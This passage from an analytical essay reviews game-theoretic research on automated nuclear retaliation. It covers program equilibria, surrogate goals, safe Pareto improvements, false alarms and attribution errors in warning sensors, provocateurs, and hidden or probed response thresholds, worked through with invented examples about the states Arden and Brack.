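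The matching rule is also fragile, because two programs that would behave identically fail the test if their texts differ at all. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, calls such equilibria "very brittle". It studies programs that run the opponent's code and respond to what it does, an approach that builds on *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018). Two such programs could simulate each other forever. One remedy is for each to act without simulating in a small random share of cases.

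Fragility matters most when the fallback is severe. In the alert example, a mismatch only makes both countries miss a chance to stand down. If the fallback were an attack, a routine software update on one side could start a war.

The larger obstacle is that rivals will not show each other their code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that, for agents in general, having to reveal strategies or source code "may be impractical". Revealing a retaliation system's code would also be dangerous, since it contains the exact rule that triggers retaliation. Brack would also need to inspect Arden's system to know that the published program was the one connected to the missiles.

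### Revealing secrets on conditions

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, extends program equilibrium to players with private information. Each program chooses an action and whether to reveal its owner's private information, depending on what the other programs will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the paper as the first study of program equilibrium under private information.

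In the dispute over the strait, suppose a low-cost Arden can prove that its costs are low. Its program releases the proof only if Brack's program is committed to leaving Arden 60 per cent once it receives the proof. Arden then gets 0.60 instead of the 0.50 it would get from war, and Brack gets 0.40 instead of 0.25. If no proof arrives, Brack takes 80 per cent as before. When high and low costs are equally likely, Brack's average result rises from 0.525 to 0.60, and war no longer happens.

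A high-cost Arden can lose from this arrangement. Without proof of Arden's costs, if Brack thought there was only a 30 per cent chance that they were high, it would take the safe half and leave Arden with 50 per cent. Once a low-cost Arden can prove its costs are low, Brack can infer high costs from silence, and a high-cost Arden keeps only 20 per cent. A state whose deterrent is weaker than it looks would probably refuse to take part.

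Military secrets are also hard to reveal for only one purpose. Brack's negotiating program may be unable to use the information against Arden, but Brack's officers can read it too and plan around it. If Arden reveals a gap in its radar coverage, Brack may still be able to exploit that gap in the next crisis. Conditional disclosure works better for evidence that proves a capability without showing how to defeat it, such as proof that enough submarines are at sea that doesn't reveal their positions.

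### Aiming threats at something harmless

Another approach accepts that threats will happen and tries to make them less destructive. An agent with a surrogate goal is made to care about something meaningless, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will threaten that instead. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first account in 2017.

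Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, because the threat matters to her, but if she refuses and Bob carries it out, nobody dies.

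Surrogate goals do not meet the first condition for a robust system, that an adversary should gain nothing from a threat. Baumann wants adopting a surrogate goal to be "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive. If it makes threats less attractive, Bob has a reason to punish Alice for adopting it, and he would aim that punishment at her life. He will threaten her more often if it makes threats more attractive.

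Neutrality is difficult to achieve with nuclear threats. Suppose Arden programs its machine to value an empty sea platform as much as a city. By the earlier calculation about threats and concessions, if Brack would lose ten times the value of the strait by attacking the city, it must be about 91 per cent confident that Arden will concede before the threat is worth making. If Brack would lose only half the value of the strait by sinking the platform, 33 per cent is enough. Brack therefore has reason to make threats more often if it would lose less by attacking the substitute than by attacking the city, and little reason to accept the substitute if it would lose more.

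Arden may not know which target Brack would lose less by attacking. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann describes this private information as one of two main obstacles to his proposal. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models a threatener who alone knows what he would lose by carrying out each threat, including through damage to his reputation and the reactions of third parties. Those losses differ greatly between destroying a city and sinking an empty platform.

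Baumann adds that the substitute must not interfere with ordinary decisions, so he suggests a goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary bargaining, which he thinks is difficult. The threatener must also believe that the agent has really changed. After the change, the agent has a reason to hide its new goal, because people can only threaten it with the sphere if they know it cares about the sphere. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. He also warns that Bob might threaten both targets at once to increase the pressure. As a partial remedy, he suggests a substitute without an upper limit, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere.

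Surrogate goals face some difficulties specific to nuclear forces. A disarming strike destroys weapons that could be used against the attacker, and he can't get that benefit by striking a substitute. Surrogate goals can therefore redirect only harm meant to pressure their owner. The person deciding whether to concede must also have the surrogate goal, but Baumann thinks people would find it hard to change their own goals this way. A president who still made the decision but lacked the surrogate goal would ignore a threat against an empty platform, and Brack would go back to threatening the city.

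Arden's automated response would need to change too. If the machine launched real missiles over the loss of the platform, as it would over the loss of a city, a harmless act would start a nuclear war.

### Changing the game that delegates play

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalizes this idea to people or states (the principals) that leave a decision to delegates, such as officials under contract or software agents. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the delegates would have handled the original dispute.

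In Oesterheld and Conitzer's invented example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or give way. Both commissions raise armies, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both demand the desert, a devastating war follows. The two countries then agree to new instructions that forbid the commissions to raise armies but require them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The table gives the first country's result first.

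| What the commissions choose | Original result, with armies | Score the commissions use under the new instructions | What the countries actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both give way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer expect them to make the same choices, but a harmless standoff now replaces war. If each commission independently demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, the original instructions lead to war in one case in sixteen and each country averages 0.75. Under the new instructions, each averages 1. Neither country has to estimate these probabilities before agreeing, because neither is worse off in any row of the table.

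The argument assumes that delegates never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that names and context might affect delegates' choices. A commission might not treat an unarmed standoff as seriously as a war, even if instructed to. If it used the standoff's real value of 1, it would always demand the desert, and a country that would otherwise have won the desert outright might get 1 instead of 2.

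Each country also has a strong incentive to cheat. If one secretly raises an army, it gets 5 and the unarmed country gets −5, which is worse than war. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore make each instruction conditional. The delegate plays the new game if the other side's instruction is analogous, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. This again requires each side to see the other's instructions. If the other side cheats undetected with probability e, an honest country averages 1 − 6e, which is better than the original 0.75 only if e is below about 4 per cent.

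*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for SPIs based on promises that others can verify afterwards, which requires less openness in advance. Verifying afterwards could suit a promise about something visible, such as not massing troops on a border. It is much less useful for a promise about nuclear launch, because the side that discovers the breach may no longer be able to respond.

In other versions, the agents first choose their actions, then replace any conflict that would result. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's variants, delegates choose as if they were playing the original game, but carry out a peaceful result whenever their choices would lead to war. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a similar step, called renegotiation, for programs that can read each other's code. If their default choices would produce a wasteful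 outcome, the programs switch to one that is better for both.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this kind of replacement may not work in a game of Chicken, where drivers win admiration because the risk is real. Nuclear brinkmanship has the same problem. If Brack's leaders know that a collision won't be real, they show no resolve by refusing to swerve, and they may look for a way to create a real danger instead.

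The two sides may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In another version of the desert dispute, a clash could be settled peacefully by giving the desert to one country, which would prefer that rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever SPI the other side proposes, since the player will do no worse than before. This advice is sound if the original danger was war, though a government might find it hard to defend at home.

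*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to other choices between games, including choices between sets of rules. It looks for cases where one game is better than another even though nobody can predict which equilibrium the players will reach. A state choosing between two ways of handling a crisis similarly cannot reliably predict how its rival will respond to either. The method helps only if the state can work out how outcomes under one set of rules correspond to outcomes under the other.

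Some safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) need only one side to change its instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. The first robot has an incentive to steal it, so the second guards it closely, which slows both down. The first robot's owner rules out stealing and adjusts how the robot scores the remaining options. The second robot can then stop guarding the resource. Payoffs of 2 and 4 for the two owners become 3 and 5, and payoffs of 4 and 2 become 5 and 3.

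A one-sided change suits military rivals better, because Arden could restrict its own machine without an agreement with Brack. But Brack would relax its guard only if it could see that the restriction was real, so Arden would have to reveal at least that part of the system.

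## Models of retaliation when the warning may be false or point to the wrong attacker

In the threats and bargains described so far, Arden's machine responds to what Brack does. A real machine can respond only to its sensors, which may report an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or attribute an attack to the wrong state. An adversary who knows this will consider it when deciding what to risk, so these errors affect deterrence as well as safety.

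### The chance of retaliation, with and without an attack

Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies a group of states that would own nuclear weapons jointly and vote on whether to retaliate. No such group exists, but the model is simple enough to apply to a machine with several sensors. R is the chance of retaliation after a real attack, and F is the chance of retaliation when the adversary has not attacked. (R is a probability here, unlike the R in the definition of a robust system.)

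Let B be the adversary's gain from an attack that goes unpunished, and C its loss if retaliation follows. If the probability of retaliation is R, attacking is worth (1 − R)B − RC on average. If refraining is worth zero, the adversary attacks when R is below B/(B + C). For Brack's seizure of the island (B = 1, C = 10), the threshold is again about 9 per cent.

If an attacker's loss from retaliation (C) is a thousand times its gain from attacking (B), a 0.1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. A state that threatens nuclear retaliation can therefore deter a rational opponent even with a system that usually fails to respond. Because that state would suffer enormously from a mistaken launch, it has good reason to accept a lower chance of retaliating after a real attack (R) in return for a lower chance of launching by mistake (F).

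Suppose Arden's machine has three sensors with independent errors. Each detects 90 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of occasions when there is no attack. If the machine requires at least two alarms, R is the chance that exactly two sensors detect the attack (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243) plus the chance that all three do (0.9³ = 0.729), which comes to 0.972. The same calculation with 5 per cent in place of 90 per cent gives F. The table also shows what happens if an adversary can make one sensor report an attack that isn't there, or blind one sensor before attacking.

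| Alarms required | R | F | F if one sensor is faked | R if one sensor is blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.999 | 0.143 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Two of three | 0.972 | 0.00725 | 0.0975 | 0.81 |
| Three of three | 0.729 | 0.000125 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Four of five | 0.919 | 0.00003 | 0.0005 | 0.656 |

Requiring three alarms instead of two makes mistaken retaliation 58 times less likely, and R is still far above the 9 per cent needed to deter Brack. A nuclear-armed state would easily choose the three-alarm rule if sensors failed only by accident. But under that rule Brack can prevent any retaliation by blinding one sensor, whereas under the two-alarm rule it would still face an 81 per cent chance of retaliation.

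A third state that wants Arden and Brack to fight might fake an attack by Brack. Once it has faked an alarm on one sensor, a false alarm from either of the other two is enough to satisfy the two-alarm rule, so F rises from 0.7 per cent to almost 10 per cent.

Arden could program the machine to count a dead sensor as an alarm, because an attacker may have destroyed it. Blinding a sensor would then no longer protect Brack, but a blinded sensor or a power cut would raise F just as a faked alarm does. Adding sensors works better. With five sensors and a four-alarm rule, Arden gets a higher R and a lower F than with three sensors and a three-alarm rule, and blinding one sensor doesn't disable the machine.

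All these figures assume that errors are independent. Aambø makes the same assumption about voters and calls it "highly unlikely" to hold in practice, since allies share intelligence and influence one another. Sensors can also share a cause of error. If something fools every sensor at once on one occasion in a thousand, F under the four-of-five rule rises more than thirtyfold, from 0.003 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Adding a sixth or seventh sensor would barely reduce that figure.

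Aambø also compares ways of dividing the votes among four states, using fourteen invented sets of error rates. Equal votes separate real attacks from false ones best on average, and letting one state decide alone does worst. The best threshold is two votes out of four. With one set of nearly random votes excluded, it gives an average R of 0.92 and an average F of 0.12.

This ranking of thresholds uses R − F, which is a poor measure for nuclear weapons because it gives a missed retaliation and a mistaken one the same weight. In one of the fourteen cases, each member votes to retaliate after 75 per cent of real attacks and 10 per cent of false ones. Requiring two votes gives an R of 0.95 and an F of 0.052, while requiring three gives 0.74 and 0.004. The two-vote rule has the higher R − F, but it makes mistaken retaliation about fourteen times as likely, and its higher R adds no deterrence if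 a small chance of retaliation is already enough to deter an attacker.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an F of 0.7 per cent can produce far more false responses than correct ones, because the system must decide every day whether to respond and real attacks are extremely rare. Suppose the sensor figures apply to each day and the chance of an attack on any day is one in 100,000, or about one attack in 270 years. Ten million days would then include about 100 attacks. The two-alarm rule would respond to 97 of them and also on about 72,500 days without an attack, so only one response in 750 would be to a real attack.

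Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly. If a is the chance of an attack before the alarm, the chance afterwards is

Ra / [Ra + F(1 − a)].

Under the three-alarm rule, only about 5.5 per cent of responses would be to real attacks, so roughly seventeen in eighteen would still be mistakes. The rule produces one mistaken response every 22 years on average. That is an excellent record for a system that only wakes a duty officer, but a system that launches missiles would have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one mistaken launch in fifty years.

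The same alarm is more likely to signal a real attack during a crisis. If the chance of an attack that day is one in a hundred before any alarm, two alarms make an attack 58 per cent likely and three make it 98 per cent likely. An officer who dismisses an alarm in a quiet month but takes it seriously during a confrontation is therefore reasoning correctly.

A machine with a fixed rule does not make this adjustment. Arden could set it to require less evidence when political tension is high, which would be a sound use of Bayes' rule if nobody were manipulating the tension. But anyone who can cause a crisis could then make the next false alarm more likely to trigger retaliation.

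### How one aggressor shelters another

False alarms weaken deterrence as well as endangering the innocent. In Aambø's condition for an attack, an adversary loses nothing by refraining. But if Arden's machine may fire on Brack by mistake, Brack's expected payoff from refraining is −FC, and Brack holds back only if (1 − R)B is no greater than (R − F)C. If R is 50 per cent and there are no false alarms, C must be at least equal to B to deter Brack. If F is 48 per cent, C must be at least 25 times B, because attacking raises Brack's chance of suffering retaliation by only two percentage points.

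In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) build a model around this difference between R and F, with several possible attackers instead of one. They had cyberattacks in mind, where the victim often cannot tell who is responsible.

In their model, at most one potential attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and chooses whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which may show nothing unusual or point to one of the potential attackers with some degree of confidence. Retaliation lowers its target's payoff by 1. An attacker strikes if its gain, measured on the same scale, is greater than the amount by which striking raises its chance of suffering retaliation.

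The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty attacker and loses 1 − y by hitting an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it puts the probability of guilt above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, it must be more than 75 per cent sure. It can err through a false alarm, a missed attack or misidentification (blaming the wrong attacker).

Suppose Arden has a second rival, Dorn. One signal points to Dorn and follows 80 per cent of Dorn's attacks and 20 per cent of Brack's. Another points to Brack, with the percentages reversed. Assume there are no false alarms and that both rivals have equally frequent opportunities to attack and take 10 per cent of them. A signal pointing to Dorn then makes Arden 80 per cent sure that Dorn attacked, so Arden retaliates against Dorn if it requires 75 per cent certainty.

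Now suppose Brack attacks more often, at 30 per cent of its opportunities. When a signal points to Dorn, Arden is only 57 per cent sure that Dorn attacked, because Brack's attacks now cause more of these signals. Arden is not sure enough to retaliate, so Dorn can attack without being punished. If Dorn responds by attacking at half of its opportunities, Arden is only 71 per cent sure that Brack attacked when a signal points to Brack, so Brack can also attack without retaliation.

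This process has a limit. Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium, because suspicion of a state depends on how often it attacks compared with the others. If Brack and Dorn both double their attacks, both look more guilty than before, since a smaller share of the signals are false alarms.

Arden therefore cannot safely concentrate on its worst enemy. If it assumed that every attack came from Brack, Dorn could attack without facing retaliation, and Brack could then hide its own attacks among Dorn's. Baliga and colleagues raise this objection to the 2018 American defence strategy, which singled out Russia and China.

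### When better information weakens deterrence

Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in this model. So does detecting more attacks, provided the defender can identify the newly detected attackers as well as it identifies the others. But a defender may be better off missing an attack than detecting it without being able to identify the attacker. If some of Brack's attacks produce the signal that points to Dorn, that signal is weaker evidence against Dorn. If Arden missed those attacks, it could respond to the remaining signals with more confidence.

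Better detection can therefore weaken deterrence. In one of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender and must be 75 per cent certain who attacked before it retaliates. The possible attackers are Israel and Saudi Arabia. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes half. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Iran can no longer be sure enough about apparent Saudi attacks to retaliate, so Saudi Arabia attacks more, which makes Iran less sure that apparent Israeli attacks are Israeli. In the new equilibrium, Iran never retaliates and both attackers take every opportunity.

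More certainty about a single attacker can also backfire. In a second example, a warning signal appears after 75 per cent of attacks and 25 per cent of the time when there is no attack. The attacker would gain a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, and the defender retaliates if it is at least 50 per cent sure it has been attacked. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes a quarter of the time.

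The defender then discovers a piece of computer code that proves the attacker's guilt and that it can find in a quarter of attacks. When the warning appears without the code, the defender has more reason to suspect a false alarm, so it retaliates less often. The attacker responds by striking a third of the time instead of a quarter.

Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender can lose by seeking too much certainty, if being attacked does enough harm. In the same example, better evidence also reduces the chance of retaliating when nobody has attacked, from 12.5 to 5.6 per cent. That benefit matters more for nuclear forces, and a state that fears a mistaken launch more than an additional attack would still want the better evidence.

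The choice of weapon has a similar effect. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always strengthens deterrence, but adding a weaker one can undermine it, because a defender who is unsure who attacked will be tempted to use the weaker weapon instead of the stronger one. This counts against Schelling's suggestion of dividing a large threat into smaller ones, at least when attribution is doubtful. However, the model leaves out some of the strongest reasons for restraint, including the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

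### Whom a false flag imitates

A third state that wants Arden to fight Brack can fake a sensor reading, or it can attack Arden and make the evidence point to Brack. Baliga and colleagues extend their model by letting one attacker imitate the others. Other things being equal, this attacker most often imitates a state that attacks frequently, whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, and whose methods are easy to copy.

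An attacker can hide more easily by imitating a state that attacks often, because evidence against such a state is usually correct. When a signal points to a state that rarely attacks, the defender has more reason to suspect imitation. It also helps the imitator if the other state's real attacks nearly always point to that state, because the defender is then more inclined to believe any signal that does.

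If a state tries to prevent mistakes by making its own launches easy to recognise, it also gives imitators a convincing signature to copy. The risk depends on whether they can copy it. Hackers can route an attack through another country's computers, but it is hard to launch a missile from another country's silos. The result therefore applies best to cyberattacks on warning systems and to missiles fired from the open ocean.

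### Choosing the rule in advance

Baliga and colleagues also ask what the defender should do if it can commit to a rule before seeing the signal, as the owner of an automated system can, instead of deciding afterward. Every attacker strikes less often or equally often under the best rule than it would without commitment. The rule involves more retaliation after some signals and may involve less after others.

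They show this with an example in which the attacker has an opportunity to strike half the time. The defender sees ambiguous evidence a third of the time whether or not the attacker strikes. It sees strong evidence half the time if he strikes and a sixth of the time if he does not. Otherwise, it sees nothing unusual.

| | No commitment | Best commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation after ambiguous evidence | 50% | 0% |
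| Retaliation after strong evidence | 50% | 75% |
| Overall chance of an attack | 50% | 25% |
| Overall chance of retaliating when nobody has attacked | 12.5% | 9.4% |

In this example, retaliating after ambiguous evidence does not deter attacks, because the attacker is equally likely to face retaliation whether or not he attacks. A defender without a commitment still retaliates, because attacks are so common that the evidence has an even chance of being right. Once the firm response to strong evidence has deterred half of the attacks, ambiguous evidence is more likely to be a false alarm, and the defender does better to ignore it.

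The result also holds beyond this example. If one signal is more informative than another about a particular attacker, and points to nobody else, a defender who can commit in advance should favour retaliating after the more informative one. Baliga and colleagues use this to criticise a proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack that comes from their territory, since a server's location is weak evidence of who is using it. They also advise directing the additional retaliation at the adversary who is easiest to deter, even if another is more aggressive, because a tougher rule does little to deter an adversary who will attack whatever happens.

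This is a useful argument against building a machine that retaliates after every alarm. But the model assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew who was guilty, which is uncertain after a nuclear attack. It also assumes that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. A secret improvement in Arden's sensors would not change Brack's behaviour, so it could not weaken deterrence in the way the examples describe.

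### When each side fears the other's fear

If both Arden and Brack can strike first, each must also consider that the other may attack out of fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could build on each other until they caused a war that neither side wanted. He compared the problem to an armed householder confronting an armed burglar, when each may shoot only because he expects the other to.

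Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Let P be the chance that the other side attacks irrationally. Waiting is worth (1 − P) − Ph, and attacking is worth (1 − P)h, so waiting is better as long as P is below 1 − h. That limit is 50 per cent if h is 0.5 and 10 per cent if h is 0.9.

In this model the fears do not accumulate, although Schelling expected them to. If P is below both sides' limits, both know that neither has a reason to strike in self-defence, and the danger stays at its original level. If P is above either side's limit, that side attacks, the other expects this, and both attack at once.

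The limit depends on how likely a surprise attack is to succeed. When h is 0.9, the limit rises from 10 per cent to 55 per cent if each side's warning system has an even chance of detecting an attack in time. Schelling noticed that a state may therefore gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one so that they can do business.

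If warning systems make mistakes, each side's fear can increase the other's. When Arden thinks an attack is more likely, it may require less evidence before responding, so that it misses fewer real attacks. This makes it more likely to attack Brack after a false alarm. Brack then has more to fear and also requires less evidence, which increases the danger to Arden. This can happen without either side panicking, because each is making a sensible adjustment to its own system.

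An invented example shows how much the strength of the reaction matters. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake in a crisis is 0.1 per cent plus a fraction k of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 0.2 per cent if k is 0.5 and at 1 per cent if k is 0.9, but if k is 1 or more, they keep rising until war is certain. Nobody knows the value of k for real forces. A machine that adjusted its threshold to the other side's alert level would have a k built into its program, and two such machines could go through many rounds of adjustment before anyone noticed.

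In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling turned from fear to the events that might set it off, such as false alarms, accidents and deliberate mischief by a third party. He insisted that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An unexplained explosion leads to war only if a government decides to attack in response, and governments decide this hastily only when they believe that striking first brings an enormous advantage.

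With automated launch, the owner decides in advance when to launch by setting the rule. Schelling recommended constraining the launch decision as well as preventing accidents, and here any such constraint has to be built into the rule.

Schelling's other remedy was to make weapons more likely to survive an attack, so that their owner has time to check a doubtful alarm. An enemy who knows this also has less reason to hurry. Schelling pointed out that keeping bombers in the air might cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground but still make accidental war less likely.

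The danger continues after a false alarm has passed. If both sides have gone on high alert, the side that relaxes first gives the other a better chance of a successful attack, but staying on alert makes further accidents and misunderstandings more likely. Schelling thought the two sides would need to stand down together and should work out how to do so before a crisis.

### Third parties who provoke a war with messages

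A third party may be able to start a conflict without deceiving any sensors. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), by Baliga and Sjöström, shows how a public message can do this even when everyone knows what the sender wants. Their examples include the 2001 attack on India's parliament by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence service.

In the model, the leaders of two countries each choose between an aggressive and a peaceful action. Each leader has a cost of acting aggressively that the other leader doesn't know. An extremist in one country knows its leader's cost and can send a message that both leaders hear. He wants his own leader to be aggressive and the other leader to be peaceful.

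Suppose the extremist lives in Arden. Being aggressive brings each leader a loss that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A leader also gains 2 by being the only aggressor, and loses 6 by being peaceful when the other is aggressive. Leaders whose loss from being aggressive is below 2 are always aggressive, and those whose loss is above 6 are always peaceful. Those in between are aggressive if they think the other leader is likely enough to be. With no extremist, each leader is aggressive a third of the time, and both are peaceful 44 per cent of the time.

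The extremist sends a provocative message only when it will change his own leader's choice, which in this example means when the leader's cost is between about 3.4 and 4.4. Brack's leader understands this, so when he hears the provocation, he expects Arden to be aggressive and acts aggressively himself unless his cost is above 6. Arden's leader expects that response and becomes aggressive too, so the message makes each side's fear of the other correct even though it contains no evidence of an attack.

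The extremist's silence also does some harm. If no provocation comes, Brack's leader learns that his opponent is not one of the moderates whom a provocation would have made aggressive. Those moderates would have been peaceful without one, so ruling them out makes him think aggression slightly more likely than he would if there were no extremist. Taking both cases together, the extremist's presence lowers the chance that both leaders are peaceful from 44 to 36 per cent. Even Arden's most aggressive leaders do worse than they would without the extremist, because Brack is more often aggressive towards them.

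The leaders could try to agree to ignore him, but Baliga and Sjöström explain that this is difficult. Each leader wants the other to be peaceful, whatever he plans to do himself, so an appeal for calm doesn't show what he intends. A leader who doesn't respond may also look weak and lose support at home.

An extremist who is unsure of his own leader's views may send a provocative message that makes Brack aggressive while Arden stays peaceful, which is the worst result for the extremist. This failure is more likely when tension is low. When tension is already high, he has less to lose and more to gain by sending the message.

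The argument also requires that aggression by one side makes the other more aggressive. In a game like Chicken, aggression makes the other side more likely to back down, so a provocateur has no influence. A pacifist in Arden does have some, because a peace rally there makes Brack bolder and frightens Arden's leader into yielding. Baliga and Sjöström's later paper, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2016), finds that a dispute resembles Chicken when conflict would be very destructive or when moving first brings only a small advantage. This offers some reassurance about provocateurs between nuclear powers with secure forces, but not about coercion, because each side is also more willing to issue a challenge, expecting the other to concede, when conflict would be more destructive.

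A provocateur's message would not directly affect a machine that responds only to sensor evidence, but it can influence the people who control the machine. If the message persuades Arden's leaders to put their forces on alert and lower the number of alarms required for a launch from three to two, a mistaken launch becomes 58 times as likely under the figures used earlier, even though Brack has done nothing.

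## Uncertainty about the system: secrecy, bluff, probing and acts kept below the threshold

In most models of retaliation based on uncertain evidence, the attacker knows the rule for retaliating. In practice, the system's owner decides how much of that rule to reveal. Arden could publish its rule, hide the whole system, or let Brack suspect that the system exists without revealing what would trigger it. Brack can exploit each choice in a different way.

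### A known threshold and a hidden one

Suppose Brack can choose the size, x, of a provocation. Brack gains x if Arden's machine does not retaliate and loses 20 if it does. The machine's response threshold is the smallest x that triggers retaliation.

If Brack knows that the threshold is 6, it acts just below 6 and takes no risk. In effect, the machine deters only acts that would reach the threshold.

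Now suppose Brack knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 10. The average is still 6. For any x in that range, the chance of retaliation is (x − 2)/8, so Brack's expected result is

x(10 − x)/8 − 20(x − 2)/8.

This is 2 when x is 2, about 0.1 when x is 3, and −2 when x is 4, and it keeps falling as x grows. Brack's best choice is 2, about a third of what it would take if it knew the threshold was 6.

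Arden could restrain Brack just as well by announcing a threshold of 2, but it would then have to retaliate against every accident above that size. The table shows the difference.

| Arden's rule | Brack's best provocation | Chance that an accidental act of size 4 triggers retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Known threshold of 6 | Just below 6 | 0 |
| Known threshold of 2 | Just below 2 | 100% |
| Hidden threshold between 2 and 10 | 2 | 25% |

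Hiding the threshold is therefore a compromise, and it works only if Brack estimates the range correctly. If Brack's intelligence service wrongly reports that the threshold lies between 6 and 10, Brack will choose 6, believing it safe, and face a 50 per cent chance of retaliation. Arden may not have wanted a war over an act of that size either. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, call this inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but does not know that it is crossing a rival's red line.

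The result also depends on how much Brack fears retaliation. If it stood to lose 4 from retaliation instead of 20, its best choice would be 3, and it would accept a 12.5 per cent chance of setting off the machine.

### Salami tactics and probing

Brack can also make a large gain in small steps. Schelling described these "salami tactics" in *Arms and Influence* (1966). His example is a child told not to go in the water, who sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little. No single step seems worth punishing, and soon the child is swimming and his parents are telling him only not to swim out of sight.

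If Arden's machine applies its hidden threshold to each act separately, Brack can make five provocations of size 2 and gain 10 without risk. Arden could instead apply the threshold to the running total, and Brack would then stop at 2, because adding even 0.1 would bring a one-in-eighty chance of losing 20. But the total would also include accidents and sensor errors, so years of harmless incidents could bring the machine close to firing. Arden would have to decide when old incidents stop counting, and Brack would try to find that out too.

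Brack can also probe a hidden threshold that never changes, testing the system to learn how it responds. Each unpunished act shows Brack that the threshold is higher than that act. Suppose Brack expects ten opportunities and any retaliation would end the contest. Ten provocations of size 2 would gain it 20. If it tries size 4 instead, there is a 25 per cent chance that the first attempt triggers retaliation and loses it 20, but if nothing happens it can safely repeat the act nine times, for a total gain of 40. Its expected result is 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 20, or 25. A hidden threshold that would restrain Brack in a single encounter may therefore fail in a long rivalry.

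Arden can make probing useless by drawing a new threshold at random before each encounter. Brack then learns nothing about the next threshold from an unpunished act, and its best choice is again an act of size 2. But repeated accidents become more likely to trigger retaliation. With a fixed hidden threshold, five accidental acts of size 4 have a 25 per cent chance in total of triggering it, because if the first does not, the others will not either. With a new threshold each time, the chance is 76 per cent.

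### Secret systems and bluffs

A secret machine cannot deter Brack, so Brack may choose a provocation of 10 and set off a war that a public warning would have prevented.

The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter. Horowitz and colleagues note that this looks self-defeating if the aim was to deter an American attack. But former Soviet officers said the system was meant to influence Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch before they lost their weapons if they received an ambiguous warning. A secret system can therefore make its owner less hasty, but it won't make a rival more cautious if the rival doesn't know it exists.

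Owners also want secrecy because proving a capability can help a rival defeat it. This problem is especially severe for cyber weapons, which often rely on software flaws the target has not discovered. According to an article in War on the Rocks, demonstrating such a weapon can weaken the threat by prompting the target to repair the flaw, whereas a missile test has no such drawback. Arden has a similar reason to hide how its warning software recognises an attack.

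Bluffing is possible when rivals suspect that a machine exists but can't be sure. In the earlier example, with a hidden threshold between 2 and 10, Brack's best provocation is still 2 if it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the machine is real. A bluff works as well as a real machine in this example as long as Brack puts that chance above about 36 per cent. At 20 per cent, Brack does best to go all the way to 10.

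A bluff becomes less convincing each time an incident goes unpunished. Suppose Arden does not retaliate after an accident of size 6. A real machine would have retaliated half the time, so Brack's estimate of the chance that the machine exists falls from 50 to 33 per cent. If Arden draws a new threshold for each encounter, Brack's best provocation then rises from 2 to 3, which carries a 12.5 per cent chance of retaliation if the machine is real. The owner of a real machine therefore has the same problem as a bluffer, because restraint below the threshold looks the same as having no machine.

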